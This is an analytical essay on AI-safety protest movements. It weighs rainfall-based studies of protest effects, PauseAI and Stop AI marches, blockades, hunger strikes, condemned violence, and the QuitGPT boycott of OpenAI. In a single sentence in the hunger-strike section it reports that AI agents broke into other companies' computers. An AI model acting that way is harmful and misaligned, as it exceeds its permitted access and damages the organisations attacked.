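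The 12-point estimate averages only two studies. Dickens used 18.8 points of Republican vote share for the Tea Party and 9.6 points for women candidates for the Women's March, the most cautious estimate in the Women's March paper. The margin of error puts the average between about 4 and 20 points. The average also combines votes for different kinds of candidate and leaves out support for policies. Madestam and colleagues found separately that the Tea Party rallies increased support for the movement's positions. An AI safety group would first need candidates whom voters could recognize as being on its side.

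Dickens left out a third study, by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios, because it failed its placebo tests. They used rain to estimate how the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 affected that year's presidential election, and found that each 1% of the population who protested added 3.3 points to the Democratic vote. But rain in the two weeks from 29 April, about a month before the protests began, seemed to affect the vote almost as much. Six of the nine placebo periods gave statistically significant results, when chance alone would usually produce none or one. The researchers suggested that places with a wet spring also tended to have a wet June. They may be right, but that makes it hard to separate the effect of the protests from the effect of living somewhere with a wet spring.

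Leaving this study out raised the average from about eight points to 12. With the study included, the average would still be 12 if the Black Lives Matter estimate were not adjusted for neighbouring counties. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US and said he would prefer to find that protests work. But the study he rejected supported that conclusion, and he published the results with and without it.

He also tested how the average would change if researchers had done similar studies, found no effect and never published them. Adding one imaginary study with no effect for each real one cuts the average to 6.4 points, which is no longer statistically significant. With the Black Lives Matter study included, it falls to 2.8. The test is deliberately harsh, but unpublished failures are a real possibility. In a review of laboratory experiments on protest that Dickens cites, published experiments found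 a larger effect on support than unpublished ones.

Altogether, the studies are fairly good evidence that large, peaceful, nationwide protests can win votes, but poor evidence about how many votes each protester wins. Dickens considered violent protest separately because Omar Wasow had found that it lost votes for the protesters' side in the 1960s.

### Criticisms of the rainfall method

Weather affects health, work, travel and much else. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon reviewed the research that uses weather this way and found nearly 200 variables that earlier studies had linked to weather. Any of them could connect rain to votes without a protest being involved.

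*From the Street to the Polls* (Casanueva, 2024) answers some of this criticism in a study of the Indignados, a Spanish anti-austerity movement. Bad weather, including extreme heat, cut attendance at its protests by about half. Casanueva used only unusual weather on the day of a march, and the marches took place at least five months before any of the elections in the study. One hot day in June is unlikely to change the local economy enough to affect a vote in November. This is a reasonable defence, and the placebo tests in the Tea Party and Earth Day studies support it.

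The estimate of 12.6 votes per protester does not account for how rain affects the people who turn up anyway. They go home early, the speakers cut their speeches short and the television pictures show a small, wet crowd. Part of the estimated effect may therefore come from dry rallies being better, not just bigger. An organiser who read the figure literally would spend too much on recruiting more marchers and too little on making the rally go well.

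Rain tends to fall on neighbouring counties together, which can make results look more certain than they are. The political scientist Alicia Cooperman showed this by reanalysing a well-known study of rain and voter turnout using decades of real weather patterns. She found that the study's estimate was less precise than it had seemed. Placebo dates also help to measure this uncertainty, and in the Tea Party study they suggested slightly more of it than the main figures did.

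A more basic limit is that the method only detects differences between places. If a march leads the national news, people in wet and dry counties all see it, and the comparison misses any effect it has on all of them, including a backlash. This matters a great deal for AI because campaigners want decisions from national governments. The rainfall method could not detect whether a single march in London changed a minister's mind or annoyed people across the country.

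### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak.

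In 2020, Chenoweth described two exceptions to the 3.5% rule. A 1962 revolt in Brunei failed despite involving about 4% of the population. In Bahrain, more than 6% joined an uprising that began in 2011, but the monarchy survived with the help of Saudi troops. Chenoweth also noted that most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%, and warned against treating a historical pattern as a law.

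The 3.5% rule also transfers poorly to AI policy. A dictator falls when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying him, and a huge crowd can make that happen. A campaign for a licensing law doesn't need the army to change sides, and an elected government can let people march without changing its policy. The few campaigns that reached 3.5% were also extremely popular already, so their size may have reflected their strength more than it caused their success. And even if 3.5% of British people, about 2.4 million, persuaded their government to ban superintelligence, companies in California and China could still build it.

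Marches against particular policies in democracies are a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. In February 2003, around a million people marched through London against the invasion of Iraq, but Britain joined the invasion the following month. Irreplaceable instead cites June 1982, when a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. It told its supporters that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". That account is incomplete. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the United States started deploying new missiles in western Europe that November. The treaty that removed them came in December 1987, after a change of leader in Moscow. The movement may well have made President Reagan keener to negotiate, but there was never a freeze.

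### How many people have protested about AI

Campaigner Alistair Stewart came up with the idea for PauseAI UK's first protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Joseph Miller, who now runs the group, told Foot that only he and Stewart attended. By early 2025, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. About 300 people joined the February 2026 march, which the organisers called the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI.

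On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK drew about 1,000 people to a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported that most were young and that they wanted an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI systems. Two weeks later, the campaign group Pull the Plug held a separate march in London about the power of technology companies and the harms AI is already causing. Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, described giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and a coachload of 35 people from Devon who were opposing a data centre near their town. The article put turnout in the hundreds, and its publisher, Socialist Worker, supported the march and had no reason to understate its size.

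Turnout in the United States has been more erratic. The July march on AI companies' offices in San Francisco drew hundreds of people (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). On 17 September, nine days after Coxon's resignation, only about two dozen people came to a rally outside a technology conference in the same city (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The July march was on a Saturday and the September rally on a Thursday morning, which probably explains part of the difference. But the small crowd also shows that a week of heavy publicity does not produce a large turnout without organising.

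The walkout of 20 October was the most ambitious American action. KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, with about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Dozens of students joined the walkout at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026). If the 50 sites averaged between two dozen and 100 people, total turnout was between about 1,200 and 5,000.

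The Tea Party rallies in the rainfall studies were far larger than Irreplaceable's walkout, averaging 815 people per county in more than ten times as many places. The two movements had prepared for a similar length of time. Irreplaceable launched in August and held its walkout in October, while the first small Tea Party protests took place in February 2009 and the national rallies in April. Irreplaceable even had experienced partners, including the Women's March organisation and National Nurses United. However, the Tea Party had a recession, a new president to oppose and a party that wanted its votes. It also chose a day when many Americans were already annoyed about tax.

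The walkout did copy the most useful feature of those rallies, holding many local events on the same day. A site with 24 people can still produce a local group if the organiser gets everyone's phone number and invites them to a meeting the next week. Irreplaceable could publish how many of its 50 sites had an active group by January, which would be more informative than attendance.

### Whether the protests double every seven months

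In early 2026, PauseAI UK claimed that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. The November march drew about 1,000 people, up from about 300 nine months earlier. Attendance therefore doubled about every five months (9 × log 2 / log(1,000/300)), slightly faster than the group claimed.

This calculation depends heavily on the February figure. Pull the Plug, which helped to organise that march, estimated that 500 people came, which would mean attendance took nine months to double. But the organisers thought each group had brought about half of the marchers. If only 150 marchers came for PauseAI, its attendance has doubled about every three months. Crowds of this size are also hard to count. Miller said that in February there was no spot from which he could see everyone at once.

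Two data points can't show that growth is steady, either. Much of the increase may have come in one jump after the September sign-ups. Even if only 20,000 people signed up and every marcher in November was one of them, just one in 20 of those who signed up marched. Miller has also said that turnout closely follows how much work he puts into organising, and he blamed a poor turnout in February 2025 on having been busy. Some of the growth therefore reflects extra staff time. That is encouraging for donors, since it suggests that money can buy bigger marches, but it weakens the case that public participation is accelerating by itself.

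PauseAI UK expects growth to continue because it thinks that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about AI, and that more of them will have seen enough as AI improves. But most people in recent polls already say they are worried. Too few of them will spend a Saturday marching, and better AI systems may not change that.

Even if the growth continued, the crowds would stay small for some time. Going from 1,000 marchers to a million takes ten doublings. PauseAI UK would reach a million in early 2031 if each doubling took five months, and in the autumn of 2032 if each took seven. At the same rates, reaching the 100,000 people MIRI wants in Washington would take until 2029 or 2030. Anyone who expects superintelligence before then can't rely on this kind of growth.

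In one of PauseAI UK's scenarios, an AI disaster that falls short of extinction frightens millions of people. Volunteers immediately share a sign-up page, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. One critic put the chance of this at about 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that protests keep doubling by a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller replied that a government is much more likely to act after a disaster, and he put the chance of the disaster at 30%. If the chance of a government response were then 50%, the overall chance would be 7.5%.

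Nobody has good evidence for any of these probabilities. The disagreement is mainly about how a government would behave after a disaster, and Miller's argument is stronger on that point. But a frightened government might act without a march, so the group's contribution would be smaller than 7.5%. It would be largest if ministers were willing to act but unsure what to do, and a million people outside were asking for the same treaty.

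## Disruption, hunger strikes and violence

A government can easily ignore a march of 1,000 people, and PauseAI UK may need years to bring out many more. Some campaigners have therefore tried acts that need only a few people but are harder to ignore.

Hunger strikes, blockades and violence put different people at risk. A hunger striker outside a company's office usually breaks no law and endangers only himself. Someone who blocks the office door and refuses to move is breaking the law peacefully, and she risks arrest and delays the people who want to get in. Violence harms other people or their property, or threatens to. Researchers often group blockades with vandalism and violence as "extreme" or "radical" tactics, so their results may not apply equally well to each.

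### The activist's dilemma

A conspicuous act can draw attention to a cause while reducing sympathy for it. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff call this trade-off the activist's dilemma. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports their six experiments on how people react to protests they see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The protests included blocking highways and vandalising property, for causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia.

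Participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also gave less support to the cause itself, and their earlier views on the issue made little difference. The researchers' explanation is that people thought the acts were immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters and so identified less with the movement.

Whether the attention is worth the lost sympathy depends on which a campaign needs more. Suppose a lawful rally reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches a million and puts off 1%. The rally gains 200 supporters and the blockade loses 10,000, but the blockade also reminds a million people of the issue. That could be a reasonable trade if Wiblin is right that most people already agree about AI but don't give it much weight. It would be a bad trade for a group that needs to win a vote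 next month.

Real protests may do less damage to a cause than these experiments suggest. Jarren Nylund and his colleagues ran two studies of disruptive climate protests, one with 178 Australian psychology students. The protests put people off the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that support fell for the wider movement or for climate action, Anthropocene Magazine (2025) reported. A study with 178 participants could easily miss a small drop. But Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, point out that the discouraging results come mostly from laboratory experiments with fictional groups, while studies of real groups more often find no harm or some benefit. They suggest that annoyance may be strongest when people first hear of a group and then fade.

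### Whether radicals help moderates

Even if a blockade makes its participants unpopular, it may help more moderate groups through a radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a campaign group whose tactics and aims the researchers varied, and then all read the same description of a second, moderate group.

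In the climate experiment, participants read that the first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Support for the moderate group averaged 73 points out of 100 among those who read the violent version and 69 among those who read the peaceful one. The animal rights experiment produced a similar gain, about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

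In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Support for the broader cause did not change in either experiment.

Only radical tactics reliably had this effect. When the first group made a more extreme demand, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, support for the moderates hardly changed. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little by itself to make PauseAI look reasonable, but Stop AI's blockades might help.

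Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments made a positive result more likely by presenting the two groups one after the other. Someone who reads about a blockade in March and a petition in June may not compare them, or may remember only that AI protesters are a nuisance. The researchers also warn that opponents could reverse the effect by persuading the public that the two groups are the same. Two smaller experiments by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, had mixed results. In one, with 485 participants, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the other, with 455, it only reduced support for the radicals.

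The best-known test on a real campaign involved Just Stop Oil, which wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In November 2022, its members disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

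That looks like a small radical flank effect. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points on the survey's scale, because 87% of people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, so the protests would account for a rise in support of about 0.02 points. That is less than one percentage point, and about a third of the actual rise of 0.06. The United Nations climate summit took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest. Nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the protests, so even the link between awareness and support may not be causal.

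Support for climate policies also rose between the surveys, but the researchers found no evidence that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil caused the rise. They found weak evidence that people who already disliked Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policies, while its admirers became more supportive.

German newspapers show a similar split. Mayrhofer and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future, which organised authorised school strikes, and Last Generation, which blocked traffic. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles tended to be more favourable to Fridays for Future. Comments in left-leaning outlets also tended to be more favourable, but those in right-leaning outlets became more hostile. The benefit did not appear over longer periods.

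This matters for AI safety because both American parties are still open to restrictions. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group had to avoid the kind of polarisation that happened over climate change "at all costs". AI safety groups are also much less well known than Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab thinks the positive effect may depend on a large movement in which people can easily tell radicals from moderates. Someone who has never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI is unlikely to like one more because of what the other did, and may well confuse the two.

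### Attention without approval

Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said that its direct action had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the protests raised the profile of home insulation enormously, and that moderate groups then made progress that led to policy changes. She may be right, although energy prices also rose sharply that winter, which gave ministers another reason to care about insulation.

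In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) measured the attention that Just Stop Oil received by counting newspaper articles over three years. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a lawful climate march in London that was at least a hundred times the size of any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month.

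Much of this coverage did not explain what the group wanted. In July 2023, 83% of 250 people surveyed had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 of the 250 could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many of the others thought it wanted to end all use of oil immediately, as its name suggests. Stop AI's name, by contrast, matches its demand. The Guardian, one of the more sympathetic papers, explained Just Stop Oil's demand clearly in 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned the group in April 2022, but in only two of 34 in June 2023. By then, journalists were mostly writing about the protesters and how to stop them.

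The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. Just Stop Oil was not responsible for the whole increase, because the government was deliberately making the licences a political issue at the time, partly by linking the group to the Labour Party. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, but concern about climate change stayed high. Opinion turned against a ban on new licences in 2023 but had returned to about its earlier level by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil made the licences a more prominent issue without turning people for or against its demand. That is close to what Wiblin wants for AI, but it took three years of protests, and some protesters received long prison sentences.

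### The hunger strikes of 2025

In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge that AI could cause human extinction, and call for an end to its development. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and at least one activist in India fasted too. Trazzi had been to a small, short PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He told Transformer that pressuring a company meant coming every day and "actually being annoying".

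Trazzi stopped after about a week. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to eat. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, when, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, Amodei never responded.

The three strikers got news coverage in two countries but none of what they asked for. A year later, Amodei called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. By then, Coxon had resigned and AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, so there is little reason to think the fast prompted his call.

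Hunger strikes have worked better when the target was responsible for the striker. The British government could not comfortably let suffragettes starve in its own prisons. Gandhi, who inspired Trazzi, thought that fasting could move people who cared about the person fasting, but not a tyrant. Amodei did not have custody of Reichstadter or any tie to him. A company may also fear that giving in to one hunger striker will encourage others. Reichstadter might have done better to ask only for the meeting, because it would have been easy to grant and embarrassing to refuse.

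The activist's dilemma may apply less to hunger strikes, because they don't hurt anyone else or make commuters late. But journalists will be less interested in a second 30-day fast than in the first, so the next striker will be tempted to fast for longer, which could kill him.

### Stop AI's blockades

Police have arrested several Stop AI members since 2024 for nonviolent protests. On 22 February 2025, members chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

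One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Her lawyer tried to make Sam Altman testify about the dangers of AI, but a court threw out the subpoena. In 2026, a jury convicted Kaufmyn, who was 68, of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences. She had faced up to a year in jail but expected about 30 days. She told Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept the consequences.

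A trial can give protesters a second chance to make their case. About 20 Stop AI members came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's hearing, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice. Stop AI faced the legal consequences of disruption without getting much of the attention that is supposed to justify them. PauseAI's lawful London march in February 2026 got far more coverage.

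### Arguments over peaceful lawbreaking

Supporters of civil disobedience argue that the danger is large enough to justify it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said at Kaufmyn's press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". If that is even roughly true, blocking a doorway is a very small wrong. Supporters also argue that accepting arrest shows more conviction than sending an email, and that a handful of people can blockade an office now, while a mass march needs years of recruiting.

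They also point out that successful movements, including the campaign for women's votes, had members who broke the law. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many failed movements did too.

A blockade could also cost a company enough money to make it change its plans. Some scholars think disruption works best when resisting protesters costs more than giving in. Stop AI's blockades are far from costing that much, because cutting a chain takes minutes and companies train AI models in data centres that may be hundreds of miles from the office.

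Opponents worry most about damage to other groups' reputations. The policy researcher Anton Leicht has argued that a popular movement exposes reasonable AI safety organisations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters". PauseAI, which sends volunteers to meet lawmakers, does not allow its members to do anything illegal, so it can easily answer a senator's aide who asks whether it was behind a recent blockade.

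Lawbreaking can also bring harsher laws for everyone who protests. British ministers cited Just Stop Oil when they defended new restrictions, and in July 2024 a court sent five of its activists to prison for four to five years. In 2023, only 29% of Britons thought prison was the right punishment when asked about nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, but a majority approved of the sentences in a 2024 survey that named Just Stop Oil. Losing many organisers for years would seriously weaken a group as small as Stop AI.

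The target also matters. Social Change Lab's polling found a slight negative link between the M25 protests and support for climate policies, but no sign of one when Just Stop Oil blocked oil depots earlier, in April 2022. Social Change Lab suspects the public minded the depot protests less because they mainly affected the oil industry. For the same reason, an AI company's door is a better target than a road, although fewer people will notice the protest.

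For now, the case for blockades at AI companies looks weak. Their benefit to moderates is small and uncertain, few people hear about them, and the public can't yet tell AI safety groups apart. The case would be stronger if AI safety had a moderate organisation as familiar as Friends of the Earth, and if the blockaders asked for something specific that a company could agree to.

### Violent protest and the 1968 election

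Violence has a worse record than nonviolent protest. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. To study the effect of violent protests, Wasow used differences in rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King, because rain made riots less likely. He estimated that the violence moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to elect Richard Nixon over Hubert Humphrey.

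Wasow's explanation is that journalists and politicians talked about civil rights after peaceful protests, especially when the police had attacked the protesters, and about crime and disorder after riots.

The estimate has a wide range, and the election was so close that even a small shift could have decided it. The finding about nonviolent protests is weaker because it compares counties with nothing like rain to separate cause from effect. Some contrary evidence comes from Ryan Enos and colleagues, who found in 2019 that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. But the public already knew the grievances behind those riots. Most people have never thought about superintelligence, so a lone attacker who feared it would have to explain his reasons to them while they were reading about his victim.

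### Threats and violence linked to AI

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Police warned that he could be violent, and he disappeared. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned all violence. When Kaufmyn's case came to court months later, nobody in Stop AI had seen him. On the livestream of her press conference, she asked him to get in touch and said the group was worried about him.

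Early on 10 April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder and other crimes, as Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say he had written about his opposition to AI companies, threatened people at OpenAI's headquarters and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. In July, his lawyer told reporters that his client had been suffering from acute psychosis and accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case, according to ABC7 San Francisco (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a seriously ill person can still take ideas from the news.

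The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some people in Silicon Valley blamed critics of AI for inspiring the attack. Telling the public that a technology could kill everyone will frighten some people, and a few of them may be dangerous. But the chief executives of AI companies have given the same warning, and it can't be wrong to give a warning just because someone might misuse it. It is reasonable to expect campaigners to leave out executives' home addresses, avoid language that treats individuals as enemies in a war, and notice when a volunteer is in trouble.

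The attack does not seem to have made the public less worried about AI. In Quinnipiac's polls in March and late September, almost the same share of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. Too much else happened between the polls to conclude that the attack had no effect, and the question did not cover opinions of campaigners.

The main groups would reject violence even if it worked, because attacking people is wrong. They also have good practical reasons to think it would fail. Hurting one executive would not stop rival companies from racing to build more powerful AI. A campaign for new laws and an enforceable treaty depends on governments, which will not want to be seen giving in to threats. Violence would also make it much easier for companies to treat peaceful critics as a security problem. Campaigners hope that AI company employees will speak up or refuse to do dangerous work,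 and employees who are afraid of protesters are less likely to stop and talk to them.

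## Pressure on AI companies from customers and staff

A company can change its behaviour without waiting for a law, so some campaigners try to influence AI companies directly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could ignore the hunger strikers of 2025 because the strikes did them almost no harm. Customers, employees and investors, however, can withhold the money or work a company needs.

Cancelling a subscription takes a minute, but each customer may pay only $20 a month, or nothing, so a boycott must be huge to reduce revenue noticeably. Reputation is easier to damage, because a few thousand angry posts can become a news story that politicians and business customers read. Employees are few and costly to replace, so a few dozen can cause serious trouble. Ordinary people have the least influence over investors. OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their money from large funds and technology companies,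 which will worry about a boycott only if they expect it to reduce profits.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI company, began in January 2026, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The organisers asked people to cancel ChatGPT and use another chatbot. They told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing, that their first Instagram post got 20 million views (*Raving Against the Machine*).

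The campaign got a second push at the end of February, when OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The announcement came hours after talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight.

The campaign's participation figures count more than cancellations. In February, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, organisers said that 17,000 people had signed a pledge that they had cancelled or would cancel. By 2 March the organisers claimed 1.5 million participants, but Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*, reports that this included people who had only shared a boycott message on social media. The organisers later told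 Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined and that the campaign had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, which is fewer than one for every 20 people who joined.

Independent data do show a sharp reaction to the Pentagon deal. Figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, show that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled, while downloads fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. But deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people will have reinstalled it later. ChatGPT was also losing ground to competitors before the boycott. Its share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69% to 45% in the year to January 2026, according to Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to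 Kill a ChatGPT?*

ChatGPT's total audience kept growing regardless. Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that it had more than 900 million weekly users in February and about 1.2 billion in early December. It therefore gained roughly a million users a day, so everyone QuitGPT claims to have recruited would equal four or five days of growth. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but nobody can measure by how much.

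### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI revised the Pentagon contract within days. The original, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the military use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

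This concession was real but limited. The "all lawful purposes" clause stayed, and the new wording covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that it had collected Americans' data by accident. According to 80,000 Hours, experts think the deal still leaves the government significant leeway.

The boycott probably deserves some credit, though lost subscriptions could hardly have hurt OpenAI within three days. Its employees were also pressing for stronger wording. Sam Altman wrote to them that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" before he wrote it publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

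QuitGPT also demanded that OpenAI's executives stop giving money to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to one of these, Leading the Future, but stopped after $25 million. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes a message Brockman sent colleagues in June, saying he felt terrible that the fund had "become so much of a distraction for people here". Several employees had together given more than $200,000 to a fund opposing it. Brockman also had many outside critics, but his message suggests that his colleagues' discomfort mattered a good deal.

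### How many customers would have to leave

Alberto estimates that OpenAI was aiming for about $30 billion in revenue in 2026. A standard subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. If QuitGPT really caused 200,000 cancellations and those people stayed away for a year, OpenAI lost $48 million, or 0.16% of its target.

To cost OpenAI 1% of the target, $300 million, a boycott would need 1.25 million subscribers to leave for a year. Most users don't pay, however. In February about 50 million people had consumer subscriptions, or one in 18 of the 900 million weekly users. If the people who quit were typical users, the number needed would be:

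(1% × $30 billion) ÷ ($240 × 1/18) = 22.5 million

That is five times the number of people QuitGPT says have joined, most of whom have apparently not cancelled anything. People who care enough to boycott a chatbot may be more likely than average to pay for one. If half of them were subscribers, 2.5 million would be enough, which is still more than ten times the cancellations QuitGPT claims.

The organisers also told Psst.org that the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market capitalisation by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so nobody could observe such a fall. To get that figure from $48 million a year, they would have to value the company at about 31 times its revenue.

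Large contracts are a better target for a small group than individual subscriptions. QuitGPT says one person at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel its OpenAI contract, which is worth over a million dollars a year. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose as much as it would from more than 4,000 individual cancellations.

For someone worried about superintelligence, a boycott of one company is also weak because it can send money to another company developing frontier AI. QuitGPT, for example, suggests switching to Claude or Gemini, among other chatbots. This suits QuitGPT, which wants to punish OpenAI for its political conduct and says it is not against AI, but it does much less for a campaign to slow the whole industry.

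*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) avoids this problem by calling for a public boycott of the technology itself, arguing that the labs have no serious plan for managing its risks. But that asks people to give up something many of them use at work. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, argues that boycotts succeed when they have a clear target and people have good alternatives. A boycott of all generative AI has no clear target and leaves people without good alternatives.

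### When boycotts win concessions

Research on earlier boycotts suggests that a company may give in long before it loses much revenue. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that major newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. Roughly a quarter won some concession. Companies were more likely to give in when the boycott got more media coverage and when their sales or reputation had already declined. King argues that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation, and that most have little effect on sales. He found that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national press coverage.

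If he is right, the number of people who quit matters largely because it gives journalists something to report. QuitGPT fits this pattern fairly well. It got a lot of coverage, its target was already losing market share, and OpenAI changed the contract before any lost revenue could have shown up in its accounts.

King's figures probably make boycotts look more successful than they are, because most boycotts never get into a major newspaper. Journalists may also pay more attention to boycotts that already seem likely to win, in which case some of the success attributed to coverage is due to the campaign's other strengths. A company can make "some concession" while changing very little.

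Users have also won a concession from OpenAI without a political campaign. In August 2025, the company removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users objected. They wanted a model that OpenAI already had and could switch back on. But OpenAI retired it six months later, in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

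### Why employees have more power

Suppose an AI company depends on 500 researchers who would be very hard to replace. If 25 of them left, it would lose 5% of its most valuable staff, whereas 2.5 million people would have had to cancel for OpenAI to lose 5% of its consumer subscribers in February. The researchers also know what the company is building, and rivals would be glad to hire them.

The best-known example of staff pressure over AI is from 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Over 3,000 employees, less than 4% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. This concession was fairly easy to make because Maven brought in little revenue compared with what Google risked by losing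 engineers.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. 80,000 Hours reports that Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for "all lawful purposes". Google also became less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud computing contract with Israel. Sit-ins are more disruptive than letters, but the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious about both.

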